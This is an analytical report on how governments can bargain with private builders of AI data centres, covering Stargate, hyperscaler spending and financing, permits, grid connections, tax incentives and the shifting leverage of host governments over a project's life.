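# How governments can respond to privately built AI infrastructure: embrace, conditional support, public alternatives and output regulation

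## Who builds AI infrastructure and what governments control

Frontier AI infrastructure means the data centres, chips, power supply and grid connections that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Private companies pay for most of it and decide where to build it. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, firms such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that own and run very large cloud data centres. The company that trains a model (the developer) may rent computing power from the company that runs the data centre (the operator). Both deal with the government of the country where the data centre stands (the host government), which is usually the American government. In May 2025 the United States held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy,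 2026).

### One project, from site to operation

Stargate is the best-known of these ventures. On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced a new company that would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) named OpenAI, SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, as the initial shareholders. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. President Trump presented the venture at the White House but told reporters that the government was "not putting up" any money, according to Glover's *The Stargate Project* (2025). He offered emergency declarations to get power plants built and favoured opening federal land to data centres.

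The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, predated the project's announcement. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* identified it as probably an existing Oracle project, which Oracle was leasing from the data-centre builder Crusoe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, Lancium supplies the site, Crusoe constructs the eight buildings, Oracle operates them and OpenAI uses the computing power. Companies compare and choose sites themselves, and no government picked Abilene. In early 2025, OpenAI reportedly had a shortlist of 16 interested states.

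States also control permits, and some grant them faster than others. Five months before the White House event, Crusoe asked Texas for permission to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant at Abilene. The state approved it six days after the request, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-centre projects. In New Jersey, the developers of a data centre for Microsoft have repeatedly failed to get an air permit for their generators. If they cannot get a "minor" permit, they will have to seek a "major" one, which would take years.

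Most projects stall over electricity. Developers ordinarily ask the local utility for a grid connection, but in Northern Virginia the wait grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024. Crusoe therefore ordered 29 gas turbines derived from jet engines, enough for more than a gigawatt (about the output of a nuclear power station). Abilene also had some grid supply from a 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022, and a one-gigawatt substation was still unfinished in January 2026, according to MForum.ru's *ЦОДы* (2026), which relays data from the research institute Epoch AI. A company that builds its own plant pays for it, but when a utility reinforces the grid for a data centre, other customers can end up paying some of the cost, which has become a political grievance. Two days after the midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI pledged to pay for all the power and grid upgrades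 its American sites need, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026).

Crusoe began constructing the first two buildings in September 2024 and declared them operational twelve months later, the fastest build Cleanview has measured. An empty building with power typically costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt, but Crusoe's chief executive put the company's figure at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants.

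The chips arrive last and cost the most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data centre's capital cost; in Epoch AI's breakdown, the share is nearer 70 percent. Abilene received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running roughly 100,000 of them by December. The company that uses the chips doesn't have to own them. At Stargate's New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Once the chips are running, the operator's problems are mostly technical. Abilene, for example, lost power and cooling for days at a time in its first winter.

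Abilene's first phase took 13 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large project takes 24 months to get from approval to running chips in the United States, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians, based partly on announced rather than actual timelines. They count only the time after a project has its major permits and a confirmed source of power, so they leave out the early stage, when a planning authority can delay a project most.

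### Where Stargate stands

By September 2025 the Stargate partners had added five sites, bringing planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and investment to over $400 billion, towards a full commitment of 10 gigawatts (SoftBank, 2025). In March 2026 an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for the AI developer Anthropic on grid power, passed one gigawatt, which Cleanview puts at five times what Stargate then had running. That implies Stargate was running about 200 megawatts, or 2 percent of the 10 gigawatts. In the same month OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to enlarge the Abilene site beyond its 1.2 gigawatts. Abilene's third and fourth buildings, due in March, were still not online in June.

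The pipeline has still kept growing. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium plant. The SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy will own and operate the site and build a $33 billion power plant for it, and the first 800 megawatts should start in 2028 (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). On 19 November Texas approved 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines for another Stargate campus, in Shackelford County, where construction was already well under way (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). After the midterms, OpenAI's finance chief said the company would press ahead with its data-center expansion (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*).

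Stargate was launched as a single company but works in practice as a set of separate leases and building contracts. Crusoe applied for the power-plant permit in Abilene, and an energy firm called VoltaGrid applied for the one in Shackelford County. OpenAI, whose models would be the reason for a safety condition, applied for neither. A government that wants to attach such a condition to a permit therefore has to find a way to bind a company further down the chain of contracts.

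### How much the companies spend, and whose money it is

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) breaks down their October guidance as $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI or data centres. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter.

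The four hyperscalers can now barely pay for this with the cash their operations generate. In the first nine months of 2026, they generated $498 billion and invested $496.7 billion, according to the Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, their operating cash exceeded their investment by $144 billion. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have stopped buying back their own shares.

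Borrowing fills part of the gap. Five companies (the four plus Oracle) issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Oracle reportedly carries more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that SoftBank would borrow part of Stargate's first $100 billion from third parties.

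Outside investors also supply money for AI infrastructure. Meta announced in October that it would sell $95 billion of new shares, most of which will carry no voting rights, so Mark Zuckerberg will keep control. Other investors buy hardware and rent it out. Financial Express' *Meta's $95 billion AI bet* describes a $63 billion arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips from the chipmaker Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the chips' future value.

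Like Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD are supporting their customers financially. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* reports that the two companies are putting that sum into Meta's share sale. In Ohio, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant is found, and to pay up to $105 billion if the site then sells for less than its value. Nvidia is doing what a government loan guarantee would do. While private companies are willing to do this, public credit is a weak offer. It would become stronger if lenders pulled back, and there are some signs of that. Elon Musk warned in October that more than 200 smaller computing firms could run short of funding.

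### What governments control

Governments supply little of the money for AI infrastructure, but builders need several things that only a government can grant. In the United States, federal, state and local governments each control some of them.

| Input | Who holds it in the United States |
|---|---|
| Land | Cities and counties, through zoning; state and federal agencies, for land they own |
| Environmental permits | Mostly state agencies, applying federal law such as the Clean Air Act; federal agencies where a project needs federal land, money or approval |
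| Building permits | Cities and counties |
| Grid connection | Utilities and grid operators, under state utility commissions and, for interstate transmission, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
| Tax | Congress for corporate tax and depreciation; states for sales-tax exemptions; local governments for property-tax relief |
| Credit | Mainly federal loans and guarantees; some state and local bonds |
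| Export licences for chips | The federal Commerce Department alone |
| Procurement | Each level, as a customer |
| Law over models | Congress and the state legislatures; Congress can override the states |

A builder that meets resistance in one place can often try a neighbouring jurisdiction. Musk's company xAI put gas turbines across the border in Mississippi to power its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, Tennessee. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale* quotes Epoch AI as saying that xAI did this "possibly to obtain faster regulatory approval". One level of government may also obstruct a project that another has welcomed. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to a Stargate site, a little over a year after the president had promised the venture "unprecedented speed". Environmental groups are now pressing FERC, a federal body, to slow the pipeline's permitting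 further. Most of Texas has its own grid, which state officials regulate, so a builder there deals with Washington less than it would elsewhere.

In the European Union, member states and their regions and municipalities control land, permits, grid connections and taxes. The Union sets environmental standards, must approve most large subsidies in advance, and regulates AI models through its AI Act. A deal that trades permits for safety commitments is awkward to arrange because the authorities that can offer a site do not write the rules for models.

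The United Kingdom is more centralised. Local councils decide most planning applications in England, but a minister can take over a decision, and the central government also controls most taxes, export licences and any law on AI models. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own planning systems. Grid connections are the scarce input. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere.

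In the Gulf monarchies, the state or companies it owns typically control land, power and a large pool of investment capital, so the same officials can offer all three. Abu Dhabi's MGX was also a founding shareholder of Stargate in America. But these governments cannot grant access to the chips. Exports of Nvidia's most advanced products to the region have required an American licence since 2023, which gives the US government some control over data centres outside its territory.

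### The four responses

Embrace means speeding up private construction with few or no safety conditions. The government makes land available, shortens reviews, makes electricity easier to get and may also cut taxes, hoping for jobs, revenue and a national lead in AI. Stargate's launch is an example. The announcement included promises of American leadership and hundreds of thousands of jobs, but no commitment about how OpenAI would test or secure its models.

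Under conditional support, the government offers similar help, money or chips in exchange for commitments it can enforce. A developer might agree to protect its models against theft, or to let outside evaluators test them before release. A clawback clause would let the government recover its support if the developer broke its commitments. Under a moratorium, which takes the same idea further, officials withhold permission to build until a legislature has passed safety laws.

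Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and allocates to users it chooses, such as universities, small companies or its own agencies. If a government instead buys shares in a private AI company, it gets whatever votes and information come with them, but the company still runs the machines.

Output regulation applies rules and liability to AI models, their release and use, and the harm they cause, wherever the models were trained. It does not restrict the construction of infrastructure. A government needs no land or capital for this, but it needs jurisdiction and the expertise to evaluate models. It can combine output regulation with any of the other three responses.

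Five questions apply to each response. How fast does building go, given that delay hurts the companies and may also hurt a country that wants the capacity? What does the public pay, including forgone taxes and higher electricity bills as well as grants? Does the response create any safety obligation, and for which company? What does the government learn about the chips, the security around them and the models they run? What can the government still do afterwards? Texas will soon be a test of the last question. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits, but she has said that she has no power to stop projects that already hold one. Thomas counts permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas plants at Texas data centres.

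## How bargaining power arises and changes over a project's life

A government's leverage over a data centre depends on what the company could do without that government. Suppose a state offers faster permits and asks for safety commitments in return. The company will accept if

C < V − O

Here C is what the conditions cost the company, V is the value to the company of the government's offer, and O is the value of its best outside option, the best terms it can get elsewhere without the conditions. V and O are both measured relative to an ordinary site where the project gets no special help. If C is greater than V − O, the company will go elsewhere.

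The government must also get commitments that are worth more to the public than what it gives up. A quicker decision does well on this test because it costs the treasury little and can be worth a great deal to the builder. But a short review may miss environmental damage, and a project that jumps the queue for a grid connection makes others wait longer.

The company also knows C and O far better than officials do, and it gains by exaggerating both. Developers propose many more sites than they will use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, counts over 1,000 gigawatts of large projects in American grid queues and considers the vast majority highly speculative. The whole country has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity. Charging a fee helps to separate real alternatives from bluffs. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of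 data-centre power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay.

### What speed is worth to a builder

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that can give rough values for V and O. It covers a hypothetical new 100-megawatt data centre that a hyperscaler funds with its own cash and equips with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The model adds up costs and revenue over twelve years of operation, plus a terminal value (what the business is still worth at the end) of eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It discounts future money at about 6 percent a year after inflation. In the United States, the total is roughly $10 billion.

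| Change to the American project | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |

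Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting, since a late data centre still earns its twelve years of revenue, only later. Delaying $10 billion of value by one year at a 6 percent discount rate reduces its present value by about $570 million, close to the model's figure. The losses don't rise smoothly with the length of the delay. The second six months of a one-year delay appear to cost only $190 million, because cash flows are modelled in whole years and a slightly longer delay can move a multi-billion-dollar chip purchase into the next year. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little.

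The model averages the case where the builder runs gas turbines or engines on site until the grid connection arrives and the case where it waits for the grid. It estimates that a US project takes 18 months to begin operating with on-site power and 30 months without. A builder with its own gas plant therefore has an alternative to the grid without leaving the state. If the state offers to cut the grid wait from 30 months to 24, the builder could still start sooner with turbines, though grid power is cheaper to run. The air permit for those turbines then becomes more valuable to the builder than a faster grid connection. Officials can offer to shorten only the delays they control, which don't include the wait for large turbines, now two to three years or more.

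The United Arab Emirates ranks first among the ten countries in the model, with a life-cycle value about 3.5 percent above that of the second-placed United States. Finland and Canada follow, India is fifth and Germany is last. The ranking is sensitive to delay. An extra year would drop the United States to fifth, and a year less would lift India to second. The baseline also predates the war between the United States and Iran. In a short-war scenario, with a six-month delay and higher shipping and war insurance costs, the Emirates fall about 1.7 percent behind the United States. In a prolonged war, they finish sixth, 7.8 percent behind.

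These rankings assume that a data centre earns the same revenue wherever it stands, so they are best read as comparisons of speed and cost, not demand. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this assumption against cloud prices and found that prices in most countries fell within a 10 percent band, with South Korea 23 percent higher. But in their model a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a project's value, more than twice the Emirati lead. They also assume that operators replace chips every four years and that each new generation earns about as well as the last. They have moderate to high confidence in the construction times for the United States and moderate to low confidence in those for other countries.

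The delay figures are probably too low for frontier developers because they also omit competition among them and the effects of expensive finance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a developer which gets its chips running sooner can train better models, win more customers and use the improved models in its own research. Their model counts revenue from renting out chips but not the value of this lead over rivals. Getting chips running six months sooner is worth more to a company if its competitors don't also speed up. A company that borrows heavily, as Oracle does, faces compounding interest during a delay, and its financing may collapse.

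### A worked example

Suppose a state can get the 100-megawatt project running six months early. If time saved is worth as much as time lost, the offer is worth about $353 million. With no better alternative, the company would accept any conditions costing less than that. Now suppose a neighbouring state offers to save three months and asks for nothing. That offer is worth $178 million, so the company would accept the first state's conditions only if they cost less than $175 million.

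| Host's offer, with conditions | Best rival offer, without conditions | Ceiling on the cost of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Six months faster | Ordinary speed | $353 million |
| Six months faster | Three months faster | $175 million |
| Six months faster, no state tax incentives | Ordinary speed, usual tax incentives | $15 million |
| Three months faster | Six months faster | None; the company leaves |

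In the third case, a state that ends its usual tax incentives while a rival keeps them uses up nearly all the bargaining power it gains from being six months faster.

Assuming that a speed-up gains as much as an equal delay loses is a simplification. The model's published losses are all for delays. In the model, a nine-month speed-up would put the United States ahead of the Emirates, so nine months must be worth more than the Emirati lead of about $350 million. As a loose check, this is at least compatible with the losses for delays of six months and a year.

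The government has more bargaining power over larger sites, because most data-centre costs rise in step with capacity while the cost of many safety commitments does not. The same six months at a one-gigawatt site would be worth around $3.5 billion. An outside test of a model costs about the same whether the developer trained it on 100 megawatts or 1,000, so a condition that looks expensive relative to a small site can be trivial relative to a large one. Conditions that take time can still be expensive. An inspection that delays the start of operations by three months costs the company the same $178 million as any other three-month delay, which exceeds the ceiling in the second case.

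The example also treats "the company" as a single firm. Where the permit holder and the developer are separate firms, as at Abilene, the bargain works only if the developer gets some of the gain, through lower rent or earlier use of the chips.

Finally, the company will discount a promise it doesn't trust. If it sees only an even chance that the state will deliver the six months, the offer is worth about $176 million. That is no more than the neighbour's reliable three months are worth, so the state has nothing left to trade for conditions.

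### After the money is sunk

Everything so far concerns a company that can still walk away. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that the balance of power changes once the company has built. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises his thesis, the obsolescing bargain, in which the first agreement favours the company but power shifts to the host government as the company's assets turn into hostages. Mines are the classic case, because a company can't move a copper deposit and the ore will still be worth digging up if the government changes the terms or takes over the mine.

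Economists call this danger the hold-up problem. Say a company spends $1 billion on buildings that it could sell for only $200 million if it left. The host government can then demand up to $800 million more, and the company is still better off paying than leaving. A company that foresees this will invest less, or ask for long guarantees first. Those guarantees leave the government with less to bargain with later, because it can't renegotiate tax terms it has promised to keep for twenty years.

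Vernon's thesis applies to roughly a quarter of the money spent on a data centre, counting only what has to stay where it is. At the usual $9–11 billion per gigawatt for a powered building, a 100-megawatt site has about $1 billion in structures and power equipment, most of which cannot be moved. The computing equipment costs perhaps $2–4 billion more, based on Epoch AI and Bank of America figures that put it at 70 to 80 percent of the total cost. It arrives last, so the operator can send it elsewhere if a dispute breaks out before then, and can still truck it away afterwards.

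But chips moved elsewhere need a site with power, and such sites are scarce. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is power rather than a glut of computing capacity. While power is scarce, the operator's main risk is lost running time. A full 100-megawatt site with new chips earns nearly $200 million a month in the Carnegie model. A month's delay before construction costs about $60 million. A month's interruption in operation therefore costs roughly three times as much, since idle chips keep ageing and newer ones push down their price.

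This exposure fades as the chips age. By the time they are due for replacement, monthly revenue may have fallen into the tens of millions. The operator then commits billions to a new set and has as much to lose as before. The host's bargaining power is therefore more likely to rise and fall over a cycle of about four years than to shift once over a long period, as it does with a mine.

Fast-changing technology also weakens the host's position. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, found that manufacturing companies did not, in general, steadily lose power to hosts as natural resource companies did. He concluded that hosts may gain power where the technology is mature and global integration is limited. Where technology keeps changing and companies spread production across many countries, companies lose power very slowly and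 may even gain it. AI looks like an extreme case. A government that seized a data centre would own ageing chips and would still depend on foreign suppliers for new ones, and the models running there would fall behind without their developer's updates. Seizure is therefore a poor threat, though this weakens the host less if it wants only an inspection or a safety test and not to run the machines itself.

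The prospect of future projects also protects companies. Hyperscalers build continually, so a state that imposes harsher terms on one site risks losing later ones. A company that breaks its word also has something to lose, because it will need permits from the same state again if it wants to expand. The first deal was most of the relationship for Vernon's mine, but states and hyperscalers expect to deal with each other again, which should restrain both as long as there is more to build.

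### What happened when states changed the terms

American tax policy offers a partial test. States exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract builders, and many have reconsidered now that the builders have arrived. Ohio's exemption cost more than $1.5 billion last year, over ten times the original estimate, according to *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks Are Now Ripping Up the Deals*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. New Jersey approved a $500 million tax credit in 2024 with a unanimous senate vote, then cancelled the remaining $250 million in 2026 by 35 votes to 4. Virginia kept its equipment exemption but passed a tax on the electricity that data centres use.

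Washington State comes closest to Vernon's pattern. Its legislators ended the tax exemption for replacement servers but kept it for new data centres, so the state still offered an incentive to newcomers while taxing companies that had already built. *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs and Infrastructure* (2026), by the American law firm Venable, presents this as a way to limit incentives without abolishing them. The governor's office expects the change to raise $60 million a year, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (2026). Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the exemption for new data centres as well, which would again treat newcomers and incumbents alike.

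The wider record gives weaker support to Vernon's view that sunk capital strengthens a government's hand. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington research institute, counted at least 25 states with bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict the subsidies. Only eight passed such laws, and only Maine repealed every subsidy. Some of the changes spared existing sites, which is the opposite of what Vernon would predict. Ohio's governor, for example, halted the exemption for new data centres. Higher household bills and the rising cost of the exemptions explain much of the backlash, and politicians might have acted on those even if the companies had been free to leave. The episode is good evidence that a state can reopen a bargain after construction, but weaker evidence that sunk capital is what allowed it to. Because the disputes were about money, they also don't show whether a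 state could add a safety condition the same way.

### What the host comes to depend on

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, shows why a host may hesitate to withdraw a tax break. Since 2008 it has exempted computer equipment from sales tax for operators that invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to SEJ's *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. In 2026 a state senate committee approved a budget that would have ended the exemption on 1 January, and the industry warned that this could halt investment. The Thomas Jefferson Institute's *First They Came for the Data Centers, But Will It Stop There?* (2026), a defence of the exemption by a Virginia think tank, made a political version of the hold-up argument, calling the move an alarm for every business in the state because the exemption had almost a decade left to run.

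The revenue from data centres helps explain why the exemption has survived. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* quotes a county economic-development director as saying that residents understood that data centres were the reason "we were building schools and keeping taxes low". By the estimates it reports, the exemption cost Virginia $1.9 billion last year, while the industry brings in about $1.7 billion for the state and $3.6 billion for local governments over five years. Local governments therefore get about two-thirds of the revenue, and they also control zoning, so the officials with the most direct power to refuse a new data centre also have the most revenue to lose by refusing it.

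*States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) points out that data centres employ a small fraction of the people that traditional factories do, so their permanent jobs create less dependence. Local revenue does not guarantee public support either. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group, cites polling in which the share of voters comfortable with a data centre in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026.

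National governments also depend on the companies in other ways. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' forecast spending on computing for 2026 at about 2 percent of the country's GDP, and the companies have since exceeded that forecast. A rule that abruptly stopped construction would therefore lower growth and share prices. A government would find it even harder to cut off a company whose models run its public services or armed forces, because it would have to replace the service before it could credibly threaten the supplier. This dependence grows while the project is operating, which is also when the company has the most money at stake, so bargaining power doesn't simply pass to the state as Vernon's account would suggest.

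### Which powers work at which stage

| Stage | What the company has committed, per 100 megawatts | Strongest government powers | What weakens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Site studies, deposits, options on land | Zoning, environmental permits, grid connection, tax terms | The company can build elsewhere |
| During construction, before chips arrive | Up to about $1 billion in buildings and power | Permits for later phases, the grid connection, export licences for chips going abroad | Earlier permits may bind the government, and the chips can still go to another site |
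| In operation | A further $2–4 billion in computing equipment | Laws on models, inspection, taxes on electricity and replacement chips, permits to expand | The government relies on the revenue and services, and the company can withhold its next project |

Before construction, a government can refuse a project with less legal justification than it would need later. Refusals do stop projects. Quaglione (2026), in *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*, writes that local opposition has led to the cancellation of at least $85 billion of American projects in three years. A government's leverage depends on how many of those companies then built elsewhere, which the figure doesn't show.

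In the middle stage, the company has sunk its first large sum and earned nothing from it. The state is in a strong position if it still has to approve something, such as the turbines for a second phase, but has little left to withhold if it issued every permit at the start. For a data centre in the Gulf, US bargaining power also peaks at this stage, while the chips still need their export licence.

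Once a data centre is operating, a government can threaten the company with the greatest financial loss, but it has fewer legal means to do so. It can't shut down a lawful data centre simply because it wants to add a condition. It needs a law that covers the site, or a right to inspect or penalise under the original agreement. It makes sense to secure that right before construction, even if the government won't use it for years. A company that knows the terms when it signs also has less reason to complain of hold-up.

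### Competition between jurisdictions

A company's outside option depends mostly on what other governments offer. More than 35 American states offer data centres sales-tax exemptions or similar benefits. EY estimates that the effective tax rate on a data centre at the end of 2025 ranged from 1.2 percent in Ohio to 16.9 percent in California among the 15 states it compared. Secrecy also strengthens companies' bargaining position. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes site selection as an often secretive contest in which states and localities fear missing out, rush into negotiations and leave community benefits to the end. Ferguson's plan for Washington would bar public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centres, which would at least let neighbouring governments compare offers.

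The two sides in Virginia's dispute disagreed about how good companies' outside options were. The industry argued that companies would stop considering Virginia if it became the only major market without an exemption. *Virginia Democrats Cannot Agree on a $1.6 Billion Data Center Tax Exemption* (webhosting.today, 2026) also reports the opposing view of Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies, that companies come to Northern Virginia for its fibre network, existing connections and federal customers, and would come without a tax break. The Carnegie figures partly support both sides. State tax incentives are worth about as much as finishing a project six months sooner, so a strong location could outweigh them. But grid waits of up to seven years have removed much of Northern Virginia's advantage as a quick place to build.

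Some computing is also easier to relocate than the rest. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that training benefits from having all the chips in one place with an enormous power supply, whereas inference (running a finished model for its users) can be spread over many smaller sites. If most new chips go to inference, faster approval of a large power plant becomes a weaker incentive. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models placing new capacity wherever in the world energy is plentiful and sending computing work there, and finds that this could relieve more than 95 percent of the capacity held up by connection delays. The result depends on governments removing barriers to cross-border data flows, and the analysis leaves out energy and data security. Privacy and data laws in many countries keep some work within their borders, and services that need very quick responses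 must run near their users. A government with a large market therefore keeps some bargaining power over inference that it lacks over training.

States gain bargaining power by coordinating, because the company loses an unconditional alternative. In the earlier example, if the state that offers six months and the neighbour that offers three demand the same safety commitments, the company can't avoid them by crossing the border, and its best unconditional option becomes an ordinary site in a third state. This raises the ceiling on what the first state's conditions can cost the company from $175 million to $353 million. But if the conditions cost more than $175 million, the neighbour would win the project by dropping them, so an informal understanding between states is fragile. A federal law that binds all of them would be sturdier.

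Under a federal law, the competition for projects is with other countries rather than between states. On the Carnegie ranking, a rule that cost American projects as much as a year's delay, about $543 million per 100 megawatts, would leave four other countries more attractive on speed and cost. The ranking leaves out India's promise of a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators, which could save an eligible project more than half a billion dollars. Unlike any state, Washington can make it harder for companies to build abroad, because it licenses chip exports and has a legal claim on American companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, finds that American operators account for nearly half of the centres' value, and ranks this potential legal reach second only to chip export controls as a means of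 American influence. Two governments may therefore have a say over the same data centre, and Washington would probably have to negotiate its claims with the host country.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a loose coalition of democracies with common rules on transparency and testing, fast approval of one another's investments, and perhaps preferential access to chips for members. Each member could then ask for the same commitments without losing the project to another member. The problem that arises between states would still recur between countries, because any government outside the coalition with power, land and a supply of chips could offer developers a way around the coalition's rules.

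States can also strengthen one another's bargaining position without any agreement. When several tighten their terms at once, companies have worse alternatives. Even in Texas, Governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending the sales-tax exemption. Ian Boccaccio, a tax adviser at the firm Ryan, considers the opposition "a passing fad" that will be gone in two years. While it lasts, a state that still welcomes projects can attract them with a smaller offer, or attach conditions that companies would have refused when they had more places to go.

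## Embrace: helping private builders move faster

While many states were reconsidering data centres, the US federal government spent 2025 and 2026 trying to get more of them built sooner. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 100 policy steps, about 30 of them on infrastructure. The president signed an order on data-centre permits the same day. Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide to the plan's infrastructure section, lists faster environmental reviews, federal land for building and a stronger grid. It also lists security measures, such as keeping foreign adversaries' components out of data centres, but none that makes a permit depend on how a developer tests or protects its models.

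### How Washington tries to cut delay

Environmental review is the delay that federal officials control most directly. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it, and a full study can take years. The act can apply to a data centre if the builder wants federal land, federal money or a permit to fill a wetland, but a data centre on private land may need no federal action and so fall outside the act. An agency can skip the study if the work falls under a categorical exclusion, which is a class of actions that normally do little environmental harm.

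The White House's permitting order, *Executive Order 14318* (2025), gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that data centres could use, and asked the president's Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new ones. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or if it protects national security. Any of four cabinet secretaries can also designate a project that meets none of these tests. Suppliers can qualify too, including chip factories and gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, but the order doesn't name wind or solar.

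The order presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost gives the government no substantial control over it, so the aid alone doesn't trigger a NEPA study. Under this rule, the government could normally lend $40 billion to a $100 billion campus, possibly becoming its largest lender, without having to study the project's effects.

The order also opened a federal scheme called FAST-41 to data centres. Under the scheme, agencies agree on and publish a joint timetable for their reviews, but they still have to carry out every review the law requires. The first data centre entered the scheme in April 2026, more than eight months after the order, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026). Texas had approved Abilene's gas plant in six days without such a scheme. The federal order may therefore save little time for a builder on private land in a welcoming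 state.

Federal land offers builders a bigger benefit, because they can avoid local zoning there. State and local zoning is among the most common causes of failure for energy projects, according to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025). In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI infrastructure, and three have since attracted large projects.

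| Site | Builder | Planned data centre | Planned power supply | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy and SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts, at least 9.2 of it gas | Leased to OpenAI; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts of gas, plus batteries | Still seeking users in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
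| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 gigawatt | About 2 gigawatts, gas first and nuclear later | Lease still under negotiation in July 2026 |

The department wanted its chosen sites running by the end of 2027, and none of these three looks likely to meet that deadline. They avoid zoning disputes but still need enormous new power plants. States also still have a role on federal land. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports that Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the agreement to supply power at Paducah. But the government gives up little by offering this land, much of which it is still cleaning up after decades of uranium processing.

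FERC, the federal energy regulator, can change some of the rules that utilities and grid operators follow when they connect data centres. It has ordered PJM, which runs the grid in Northern Virginia and a dozen other states, to set clear rules for large users built beside power plants. A data centre that takes electricity from the plant next door may need fewer new transmission lines. FERC has also approved a large-user scheme from SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States.

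Tax relief helps builders' cash flow more than it speeds up construction. Since July 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of servers and chips from their taxable profits in the year they buy them. They would eventually deduct the same amount, so the gain comes from paying tax later.

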